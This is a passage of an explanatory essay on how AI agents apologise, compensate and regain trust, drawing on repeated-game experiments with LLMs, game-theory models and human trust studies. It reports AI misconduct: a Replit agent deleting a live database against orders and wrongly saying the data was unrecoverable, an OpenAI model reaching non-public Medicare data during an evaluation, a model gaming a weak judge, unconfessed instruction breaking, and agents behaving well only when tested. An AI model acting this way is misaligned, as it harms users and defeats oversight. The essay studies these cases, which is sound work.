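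Akata and colleagues obtained similar results when they relabelled the options, changed the cover story or lengthened the game. However, the partner program never retaliated, so GPT-4 gained 2 points a round by continuing to defect. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. The partner's first defection still seems to have affected GPT-4's choices, because GPT-4 always cooperated with a partner that never defected, although it could have exploited that partner just as easily.

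The preprint *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 cooperated again from the third round when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. An apology for an accident is also meant to restore cooperation, but here the information came from the researchers rather than from an offender with a reason to lie.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked newer models what they would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. From the answers, one can calculate what would happen if one of two copies of a model defected by accident and neither made another mistake.

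| Model | Cooperated after exploiting its partner | Cooperated after its partner exploited it | Further rounds before both cooperate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | no recovery |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | about 8.5 on average |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | no recovery |
| GPT-5 | 27 of 50 | 0 of 50 | about 2 on average |
| Llama 3.3 | 49 of 50 | 13 of 50 | about 3 on average |

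GPT-4o never cooperates again after any defection, so both copies defect from then on. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instead end up taking turns defecting, as tit-for-tat players do. After one copy exploits its partner, it cooperates, as a contrite player would, while the partner defects to punish it. But it then retaliates for the punishment, and the alternation continues. Pal and colleagues identify this strategy as Forgiver, which would restore cooperation after one retaliation if the copies moved one after the other instead of at the same time.

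GPT-5 recovers quickly because it often defects again after exploiting its partner, and the two copies then return to cooperation in the same way as two Pavlov players. (This assumes that GPT-5 always cooperates after mutual defection, as players do under the two strategies that Pal and colleagues say it resembles.)

A single sentence in the prompt can change these results. When the prompt stated the probability that the game would end after each round, Llama 3.3 stopped forgiving altogether. Adding "Think about fair outcomes" moved all five models towards Forgiver, while an instruction to get more points than the other agent made four of them defect in every round. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) therefore calls on researchers to vary such details before drawing conclusions. In its own simulations, an answer that the program cannot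 read after one retry counts as a defection. An agent that chooses to cooperate may therefore be recorded as defecting because it put its answer in the wrong format, an implementation error that real agents could also make.

### Regaining trust through later conduct

An agent can also try to regain trust by behaving well after a failure. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this in a game where three copies of a model and a scripted teammate had to solve four puzzles. Each agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. An agent that relied on a wrong answer when it submitted the team's password was out of the game. Chen treated a fall in checking as a sign of trust.

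Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.9 checks a game when it had no memory of earlier games, and 1.3 when it remembered a teammate who was always right. If the teammate failed in the first game and then answered correctly in the next ten, Claude averaged 2.1 checks a game over those ten. The early failure had a larger effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 2.8 checks afterward, compared with 0.6 for a reliable teammate and 2.6 without any memory.

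In Chen's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at a teammate who had failed twice in a row, but only 24% at one whose two failures were far apart. The scripted teammate could not apologise or explain, so the experiment does not show whether doing so would have shortened Claude's suspicion. It also included only ten runs of each sequence of failures.

More memory may make repair harder. Claude Sonnet 4 usually kept cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation, but when Pal and colleagues showed it two past rounds instead of one, it defected if its partner had exploited it in the earlier of the two. *The Memory Curse* (2026), in which agents could see up to 80 past rounds, reports in its subtitle that "expanded recall erodes cooperative intent".

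An offender can also make amends through its moves. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini agents act as competing firms, each choosing how much to produce. The researchers fitted equations to the agents' choices and written reasoning. In these equations, an agent becomes more punitive when its rival overproduces and less punitive when the rival produces less than its cooperative share. Producing below that share resembles the penance of a firm that has broken a collusive agreement. But in a related game, the researchers prompted agents to punish exploitation, so some of the retaliation may reflect instructions.

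### An experiment with apologies

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) let agents apologise. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, and each model played only against a copy of itself.

The researchers assigned one of the four possible outcomes to the round for which the agents might apologise, rather than having them play it. For example, they might tell one agent that it had defected and its partner had cooperated. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason from a list. After seeing each other's decisions, messages and reasons, both made one more move.

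The payoffs were penalty points, so lower numbers were better. There were three versions of the game.

| Version | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Gain from defecting on a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Mild | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Harsh | 5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The harsh version does not meet the usual condition that mutual cooperation must beat taking turns to exploit each other. Two agents who alternate between 0 and 10 points average 5, the same as they would get by cooperating, so alternating defections do not lower the pair's combined score.

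The experiment produced 8,640 records, each covering one pair of agents. In 480 of these, the agents knew only the latest outcome and apologies were free. In another 7,680, the prompt also described an earlier round and who had apologised after it. In the remaining 480, the agents had no such history but could add compensation to an apology.

### Free apologies

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, whether or not their partner had defected too, and rarely otherwise. After apologising, they nearly always cooperated. Mistral also apologised when it had cooperated and its partner had exploited it. Claude apologised less consistently, more often after exploiting its partner than after being exploited, but sometimes even after mutual cooperation. When apologies were free, it apologised after mutual cooperation only in the harsh version, where cooperating still brought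 each agent 5 penalty points.

The next table shows what happened after an agent exploited its partner and apologised for free, with and without a description of the earlier round.

| Model | Apologiser cooperated next | Exploited partner cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini was a reliable sign that the agent would cooperate. But these models almost always apologised after defecting, so the results cannot show whether they would have cooperated as often without apologising.

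After exploiting its partner, Claude cooperated 73% of the time if it apologised and 41% if it did not. Its partner cooperated 76% of the time when Claude apologised and 46% when it did not. The pattern was similar after mutual defection, when Claude cooperated in 79% of cases with an apology and 51% without one. But when Claude was the exploited party, cooperation was less common with an apology (48%) than without one (68%).

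Mistral sometimes cooperated less when it apologised. After mutual defection, it cooperated 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% if it didn't. When one copy of Mistral had exploited the other and they had no earlier history, both apologised and then both defected. This happened in all 30 trials in which the first agent was the victim. With a history, 103 of 480 such trials ended in mutual cooperation, and in nearly all of those the agents had also cooperated in the earlier round.

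Earlier apologies also affected whether Claude apologised. After exploiting its partner, it apologised in about 70% of trials if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but in only 23% if it alone had apologised. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after defecting almost regardless of earlier apologies. A model that always apologises after defecting may be honest about each offence, but its partner cannot tell from the next apology whether it is defecting more often.

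### When the words and the next move differ

The reasons agents gave for apologising poorly predicted what they would do. After exploiting a partner, all four models sometimes said they wanted to repair trust. In the trials with a history, these cases led to mutual cooperation about 74% of the time for Claude but 23% for Mistral, and about half of the Mistral cases ended in mutual defection.

Some of the mismatches look more like confusion than deceit. The prompts called defection Option A and cooperation Option B, but Claude sometimes described Option A as the cooperative choice. In one trial, after mutual cooperation, it suggested "cooperating with mutual OptionA" to reduce both penalties. When compensation was available, Claude apologised 13 times after rounds in which it had cooperated, and each time both copies then defected. Two copies that both mistake Option A for cooperation can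 defect while trying to keep an agreement to cooperate.

In another trial, a misunderstanding made Claude appear to break a promise. Claude had defected, apologised and proposed that both agents choose Option B, while its partner had proposed that both choose Option A. Each then followed the other's suggestion, so Claude chose Option A and its partner chose Option B. Such misunderstandings resemble perception errors.

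Mistral's apologies were even less informative. In two of the published compensation trials, both the exploiter and the victim wrote that they regretted their choice and aimed to "rebuild trust for future cooperation", so a partner could not tell from the message who was at fault. Ufeoshi and colleagues do not treat these mismatches as evidence of deliberate deception, and they warn that the published examples do not show how common each kind of mismatch was.

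An apology may also affect the partner simply because it adds friendly text to the prompt. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) treats a message's strategic content and the presence of generic text as separate possible causes of its effect. To separate the two, an experiment on apologies would need to give some agents a neutral message of similar length instead of the apology.

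### Apologies with compensation

In the second experiment, an agent that apologised could also compensate its partner by taking over some of the partner's penalty points. No model compensated its partner after a round in which it had cooperated. The table shows the results for rounds in which an agent had exploited its partner, with 30 trials for each model.

| Model | Trials with payment | Average payment | Apologiser cooperated after paying | Partner cooperated after payment | Both cooperated after payment | Both cooperated after an unpaid apology |
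|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | only one trial |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.2% (4 of 22) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 35.7% | 42.9% | 21.4% | 56.2% (9 of 16) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | no trials |

Cooperation recovered completely when GPT-5.5 or Gemini paid compensation, but not when the other two models did. Claude did better when it apologised without paying. This difference comes from only 30 trials, and chance would produce a gap at least as large about 7% of the time. Claude's confusion about the options may also have contributed. In one trial, it paid 2 points, recommended that both players choose Option A, and then defected, as did its partner.

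Mistral's payments failed mainly because the exploited copy did not go back to cooperating. The offender paid every time and cooperated in 18 trials, but the exploited copy cooperated in only one. When the trials with each agent as the victim are combined, the exploited copy defected in 59 of 60 trials for Mistral, 39 for Gemini, 28 for Claude and 2 for GPT-5.5.

After mutual defection, Mistral was the only model to give compensation, averaging 2 points. It did so in all 30 trials, but 21 of them ended in mutual defection again. If the other copy also gave about 2 points, the transfers largely cancelled out.

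### Whether the payments were large enough

In the models of broken agreements, the payment must exceed what the offender saves by defecting (γ > c). Here, the equivalent threshold is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, 2 points in the conventional and mild versions and 5 in the harsh one. The average payments of 3.5 to 5.0 would have made deliberate defection unprofitable in the first two versions. In the harsh version, a payment of 5 would only have cancelled the gain, and a smaller one would have left the offender with a profit. But these averages combine all three versions, so they do not show how often an individual payment was large enough.

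A payment of 5 also splits the ten penalty points equally, a reason Gemini gave in one trial. In the harsh version, this leaves both agents with the same penalty as mutual cooperation. In the other two versions, the victim still has 5 penalty points instead of the 2 it would have had under mutual cooperation, and the offender would have to pay 8 to compensate it fully.

Models that paid more on average reached mutual cooperation at least as often as those that paid less, although Ufeoshi and colleagues see no consistent relationship. This is weak evidence that the size of the payment mattered, because there were only four models and they differed in many other ways, including how readily the exploited copy forgave.

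### Whether the payments caused the cooperation

Agents chose whether to apologise and how much to pay, so Ufeoshi and colleagues present their results as associations, not as effects of the apologies. An agent that was already likely to cooperate might also have been more likely to pay.

The results for Gemini nevertheless suggest that payment influenced the partner. Gemini cooperated after every apology for exploiting its partner, whether or not it paid. The partner cooperated in all 8 trials with payment but in only 4 of the 22 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Within each version of the game, every offending copy of Gemini received the same prompt, so whether it paid depended on randomness in the model's output. The copies that paid were therefore no more trustworthy than the others, and the partner's response probably depended on what it received.

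The payment may not have been the only cause. Agents that paid also wrote a message explaining the payment, and that message may have been more persuasive than an unpaid apology. The comparison also combines three versions of the game, and rates of both payment and forgiveness could have differed between them. The researchers could have measured the effect of the money alone by assigning payments at random and keeping the words the same.

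Pairing each model with itself also leaves little for a costly signal to reveal, because two copies of the same model with the same instructions are the same kind of offender, even if only one pays. An agent that meets other models, or agents with different instructions, can learn more from a payment. Self-pairing also means that Mistral's low rate of forgiveness cannot show how GPT-5.5 would respond to a payment from Mistral.

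The agents also lost nothing of real value by offering compensation. The researchers showed both agents their adjusted penalties before the next move, but the new totals had no further effect, so an agent that planned to defect could offer 5 points as safely as one that planned to cooperate.

### Only one more move

Play stopped after one more move, so the experiment cannot distinguish a failed apology from accepted punishment. After Gemini exploited its partner and apologised without paying, it cooperated while its partner defected in 18 of 22 trials. The same happened in 17 of the 30 trials in which Mistral paid. A contrite player and its victim would make these moves in the round after an offence, then both return to cooperation. The agents might also have returned to cooperation, or the offender might have retaliated for the punishment, as Claude Sonnet 4's answers predict that model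 would.

One move is also too few to expose a fake apologiser. GPT-5.5 was the most forgiving model when compensation was available: its exploited copies cooperated in 58 of 60 trials. It might therefore be the easiest for a deliberate defector to exploit, but this depends on whether it would forgive a second or third offence as readily as the first. Testing this would require the same two agents to keep playing, with one of them made to defect and apologise repeatedly.

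## What could make an AI agent's apology costly enough to believe

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues suggest that their results on apology and forgiveness may also apply to systems of autonomous software agents. But players in their model lose their own points when they apologise, and they cannot return under another name. An AI agent usually spends someone else's money, and its operator can restart it, rename it or run many copies of it.

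Suppose two agents exchange services in a donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9. One fails to deliver, and the other will stop dealing with it unless it makes amends. If another round follows, a reliable agent that is forgiven can expect (b − c)/(1 − w) = 20 points. An exploiter that will defect once more and then lose the partner for good gets only b, or 3 points. Only the reliable agent would therefore gain by giving up between 3 and 20 points to be forgiven.

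This range shrinks if defections can go unnoticed. If the partner notices each defection with probability q, the exploiter can keep defecting until it is caught, so it gains 3/(1 − 0.9(1 − q)) points from being forgiven. That is about 5.5 points if the partner notices half of all defections and 15.8 if the partner notices a tenth. If the partner notices fewer than one in 18, the exploiter gains more from forgiveness than the reliable agent does, and the partner can't use a payment of any size to tell them apart.

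### Whose money it is

The payment normally comes from the agent's operator, the person or company that runs the agent and receives its earnings, so it shows what the operator believes about the agent. If the operator thinks the agent is reliable with probability r, forgiveness is worth 20r + 3(1 − r) points to the operator, and a payment of 10 is worthwhile if r is above 7/17, or about 41%. To show 90% confidence that the agent is reliable, the operator would have to pay about 18 points.

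If the agent can spend the operator's money freely, the payment does not show even that much. An agent trained to settle complaints quickly might pay 10 points for forgiveness worth 3. The operator could prevent this by counting payments against the agent's performance, but the partner cannot see whether the operator does this.

An apology in the agent's name may also hide who is responsible. *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies* (Kureha, 2023) examines the objection that such apologies harm society by leading people to blame the wrong party. If the operator makes a payment, people can at least see who paid.

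### New names and shared faults

An operator can avoid paying by restarting the agent under a new name. If partners cooperate with strangers, a fresh start is worth as much as forgiveness to either kind of agent, so neither has a reason to apologise. Partners could charge newcomers an entry fee, but nobody would pay more for forgiveness than the fee. It would have to be between 3 and 20 points, and honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

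Copies of an agent cause a different problem, because an apology from one may restore trust in all of them. Suppose that a payment of 10 points to one victim persuades that victim and four other partners to keep dealing with the copies. If the copies then defect once on each partner, they gain 15 points, so even an exploiter would pay. The agent must therefore pay each partner separately, or make a single payment that grows with the number of relationships it protects.

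The models of apology also assume that honest players make occasional, independent mistakes, but copies of an AI agent can all make the same mistake in the same situation. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. But one successful repair can also correct every copy at once.

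### A bond forfeited on failure

An operator can commit itself in advance by leaving a bond with a third party. The third party returns the money if the agent performs, and keeps it or pays it out if the agent fails. With the payoffs above, a bond of 4 points makes it unprofitable to defect once and disappear. A reliable agent that fails by accident in one round out of a hundred loses only 0.04 points a round on average. A bond also deters renaming at less cost to honest newcomers than an entry fee, because they get the bond back.

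The partner can check that the third party holds the money, but proving that the agent has failed is harder. Ethereum, a blockchain, uses bonds for the computers that validate its transactions. An operator deposits at least 32 ether and loses some of it if its computer signs two contradictory messages. The signed messages are enough to prove the offence. Few failures by an AI agent leave such clear proof. If an agent deletes a file, someone has to decide whether the owner had allowed it.

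A partner who receives the forfeited bond may claim failures that never happened, as with penance and apology payments. Sending the money to a charity would remove this temptation, and experiments by Ohtsubo and Watanabe suggest that losing the money could still make an apology more credible. An exploiter may also accept losing the bond, since forfeiting 4 points will not deter an agent that can gain 50 from one offence. Bonds for agents that do open-ended work are still mostly proposals.

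Insurance makes it more likely that a victim will be compensated, but it can make the apology less believable. If an insurer covers 90% of a payment of 10 points, the operator bears only 1 point, and an exploiter would pay that to gain 3. To deter the exploiter, the operator would have to bear more than 30% of the payment or face a large enough rise in its premium.

Legal liability can deter careless operators if they expect to pay more than they save by being careless. But if a court orders the payment, reliable and unreliable operators must both make it, so the victim learns little from it about what the agent will do next.

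### Compensation from the operator

Operators of AI agents already give refunds. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. According to his public posts, the agent deleted his live database of records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent admitted a serious error and told him that he could not restore the data, but he later recovered it.

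Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and an investigation. He also announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

The agent lost nothing by apologising, and its mistaken advice could have made the damage permanent. Lemkin lost working time, while Replit bore the cost of the refund and the repairs. A customer can check that a refund has arrived, but not that the operator has become more careful. If fixing a fault costs 1,000 points and each failure leads to a 10-point refund, a company that considers only these costs will fix the fault only if it expects more than 100 failures. Customers can also abuse refunds by provoking or inventing failures.

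Separating the databases was better evidence of correction because it limited what the agent could do, regardless of what the agent promised. The separation also required Replit to change its service for everyone, not just for the customer who had complained in public.

### Rounds of accepted punishment

An agent could also do penance by working for nothing in return. In the donation game, the agent gives up c, or 1 point, in each round of penance. With the payoffs above, one round is too few to deter an exploiter, which gives up 1 point for a 90% chance of reaching a round where it can gain 3, an expected net gain of 1.7 points. Two rounds reduce that gain to about 0.5, and three turn it into an expected loss of about 0.5. The exploiter therefore refuses three rounds, while a reliable agent can still expect a net gain of about 11.9.

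The recipient can check each piece of work as it arrives, but the work may cost the operator of a software agent very little. If an exploiter loses 0.1 points each time it cooperates, instead of 1, it will accept up to 13 rounds of penance, so the victim must require 14 to deter it. A penance that looks generous to the recipient may therefore be weak evidence about the agent.

Cloud-computing companies already give customers credit for future services after some failures, which is similar to unpaid work. AI agents themselves still do penance mainly in games.

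### Reduced permissions

A customer can let an agent read a database but not change it, or require a person to approve every deletion. These restrictions are already common in ordinary software. They take up the operator's or customer's time and reduce the harm that an exploiter could do after the victim forgives it.

Suppose a lasting relationship with a reliable agent is worth 20 points to the recipient, and an exploiter would cause a loss of L points. If the recipient thinks the agent is reliable with probability r, it should forgive when 20r > L(1 − r). If the agent could destroy data worth 50 points, r must be above about 71%. If reduced permissions limit the loss to 2 points, r only needs to be above about 9%, so the recipient needs much less evidence from the apology.

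A recipient who controls the agent's access can verify directly that it is restricted. If the operator controls access, the recipient has to trust the operator's report. An exploitative agent can also wait until the recipient restores its permissions, so the recipient should restore them gradually and keep restricting the ones that could do the most damage.

Someone who never chose to use the agent cannot take away its permissions. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, suggested at an Australian parliamentary inquiry that organisations invest more in protecting their websites from AI agents. This may be sensible, but it makes potential victims pay for part of the repair.

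### Outside inspection of a claimed fix

An agent's offer to let someone else test its repair can be informative even if the agent gives up little to take the test, because an unreliable agent is more likely to fail. Suppose being believed is worth 20 points to a reliable agent and 3 to an exploiter, and each must give up 1 point to take the test. If the reliable agent always passes, it gains 20 − 1 = 19 points. If the exploiter passes 20% of the time, it can expect to lose 0.4 points (0.2 × 3 − 1 = −0.4). Without a test, an apology would have to require giving up more than 3 points to deter the exploiter.

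The result depends on how good the test is. An exploiter that can recognise the test and behave well during it may pass every time, and a fee of 1 then no longer deters it. An operator could also submit one version of the agent and run another, or choose a lenient inspector. The recipient needs to know who did the test, what it covered and whether the version tested is the one in use. Software companies already commission outside tests, but a test designed before a failure may not show whether the operator has fixed the cause of that failure.

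In theory, agents could inspect each other. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. If each program cooperates only when the other's code is identical to its own, neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would defect.

This test is too strict for most practical uses, since even a harmless difference in the code leads to defection. It is also hard to extend to language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers as well as written instructions. An inspector cannot work out what the agent will do from reading those numbers the way they can from reading a short program.

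### How people respond when a machine apologises

Most apologies from machines have no bond, payment or inspection to back them. Experiments on these apologies have mainly compared different words and explanations, with mixed results. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, count three earlier studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it did not and one in which it damaged trust further.

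In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, Kim and Song (2021) had 193 participants make investment choices with advice from an AI agent. Each participant made 40 choices in five rounds of eight, which let the researchers follow trust as it grew, broke down and recovered. The agent was either human-like or machine-like, and it blamed either itself or outside causes for its bad advice. Trust recovered better when the human-like agent blamed itself and when the machine-like agent blamed outside causes.

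*I Believe AI Can Learn from the Error. Or Can It Not?* (2023) reports a similar experiment with 150 participants, which also varied whether people thought of ability as fixed or improvable. Trust fell less among those who thought ability could improve, and when the agent blamed outside causes. Trust recovered most when people thought of ability as fixed and the agent blamed outside causes. If people do not expect an agent to learn, hearing it admit that the fault was its own may lead them to expect the same fault again.

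*Apologizing artificial intelligence* (Turel and Cui, 2026) compared AI advisers with human experts. Participants estimated weights or judged attractiveness, saw the adviser give accurate answers and then a badly wrong one, and received one of several apologies or none. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by OwnYourAI, which sells AI services, reliance on the advice fell by 0.45 for AI and 0.34 for human experts, on a scale where 0 normally means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore trust. In the weight task, apologies that blamed outside causes restored reliance better than those that blamed the AI itself.

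Some users seem to respond well when a machine blames an outside cause, the excuse that Ho considers least effective. A developer who wants users to come back might therefore teach its agent to blame bad data, whether or not the data caused the error, so a recipient needs evidence of the outside cause, such as a record of the data that the agent received.

The apology people prefer also depends on the type of error. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 participants compared chatbot apologies for biased answers, invented information and factual errors. They generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but after a biased answer they preferred one that acknowledged the answer's emotional effect. They had no clear preference after invented information. The study measured preferences, so it does not show which apology people should believe.

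An online study of 261 participants, described by TU Dortmund, measured both stated trust and continued use after a conversational agent's simulated failure. Technical explanations of the system's output restored stated trust about as much as human-like responses such as apologies, but more people continued to use the system after an explanation. An explanation may help a user decide when to rely on the system again, which an expression of regret cannot do.

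Repeated failures are harder to repair. Esterwood and Robert had 240 participants work with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied the fault, explained it or promised to do better. None of these fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes, according to the University of Michigan's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (2023). Like customers who receive several apologies for late trips, the participants had good reason to give its words less weight each time. The researchers also warn that people may bypass a robot that has since improved, so a real improvement can come too late to restore cooperation.

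### Apologising without correcting the fault

A language model can admit an error correctly and still repeat it. Ufeoshi and colleagues note that models often apologize superficially to satisfy a user, without any lasting change in the model. Developers commonly train models on ratings of individual answers. If raters prefer an apologetic answer, training makes apologies more likely, even when nobody checks what the model does in later conversations.

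A conversation also does not normally change the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The apology can affect the rest of that conversation, because the model processes it with the user's next message. But another user, or the same user in a new conversation, may run into the same fault unless the operator saves a record, changes the instructions or retrains the model.

*Beyond Bullshit* argues that chatbots cannot make morally serious apologies at all, because they echo human language and lack the necessary moral agency. This would matter to a victim who wants remorse, but a machine's apology can still help repair cooperation if something connects it to better behaviour.

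Harland, Dazeley and colleagues built such a connection in *AI apology* (2023). In their Act-Assess-Apologise framework, an agent acts and then observes the user. If the user is upset, the agent checks whether its recent actions could be the cause. If so, it names the harm, explains what it did and changes its priorities to avoid doing it again.

The framework was tested in a simulated living room. The agent had to collect rubbish and return home without leaving a table out of place or running over a cat's tail, but it could not finish the job and avoid both harms. Over 4,000 practice episodes, it learned different ways of behaving. An apology then raised the priority of avoiding the harm that had upset the user, which could make the agent switch to another learned behaviour without further training.

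In one room layout, when the simulated user cared only about the cat, the agent apologised 78 times in 80 runs of ten episodes each, and afterwards it almost always avoided the cat. When the user cared about both the cat and the table, the agent ran over the cat's tail and apologised in every episode, 800 times in all. Its accuracy at giving apologies was 99% in both cases, because it correctly identified the harm. After the first apology, its apologies were designed to admit that it could not improve further.

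In the other layout, when the user cared about the table, the corrected agent left it in place more often but frequently stopped collecting the rubbish. From half of the starting settings, it completed the task 70 percentage points less often than before the correction. This is a loss to whoever wants the rubbish collected, and the user can observe the change directly.

The simulated user was always honest, and the agent could read its reactions perfectly. A real user might pretend to be upset to make an agent give up a task or change its priorities. A later review with the same main title, *AI Apology* (2024), found very few technical studies that work towards apologies by deployed AI systems.

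### Why a confession may need to be free

An admission is useful even without a correction, because the operator cannot repair a fault it does not know about. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own misconduct. After answering a user, the model receives a further instruction to list the requirements it should have met, whether it met them, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only this confession.

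In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "12" or "18" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it admitted it had not met the requirement.

The score for the confession does not affect the score for the original answer. OpenAI researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line that lets a model collect a reward for turning itself in and keep the reward for its misconduct. Someone faking an apology would want exactly these terms, which are safe only because the confession informs the developer and does not entitle the model to forgiveness.

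Penalising a model for confessing would give it a reason to hide its misconduct. The penalty should therefore depend on the harm, not on the admission. If developers penalised every fault a model confessed, they could bring back the incentive to conceal that OpenAI tried to remove.

In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be about 9% if the model did so in half of cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

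OpenAI also deliberately trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to get high scores for bad answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was the easiest way to score well on honesty. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. Most missed confessions happened because the model was confused, and a model that doesn't recognise its mistake cannot report it.

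### OpenAI's apology to Australia

Companies that admit a fault lack the protection that OpenAI gave its model. On June 18, 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics in a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not notify the government until September 10, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The company said the model had been searching for answers during an evaluation and had not accessed personal health records.

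Kwon apologised to the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it should have given partial information sooner. He also agreed that the breach might not have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

This is why voluntary admissions are unreliable. Suppose an operator loses 4 points by admitting a breach and 10 if the victim discovers it. If the operator considers only these losses, it will admit the breach when the chance of discovery is above 40%. If the chance is 10%, the loss from being discovered would have to exceed 40 points for the operator to admit the breach. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome, but a reporting law also needs some way to discover the breaches that operators hide.

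OpenAI has accepted substantial costs. It told the inquiry that it was using a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to improve the alignment of its models, meaning how well they do what people intend. According to Information Age, the company had said a week earlier that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. Outsiders cannot easily verify these figures. The review also helps OpenAI improve its products, and the money does not go to the organisations its agents harmed.

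The Australian government has to pay to investigate the Medicare breach and review its own computer systems. Its officials can learn more from those investigations than from how much OpenAI spends, because they control the evidence. OpenAI's internal review may find more incidents, but the company decides how to search its records and uses its own models to help.

An apology can also be checked against later conduct. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests and had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports. The Medicare notice had come 84 days after the breach. New South Wales can verify how quickly the warning arrived, so the faster notice is good evidence that OpenAI had improved its reporting, but not that it had corrected its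 agents' behaviour.
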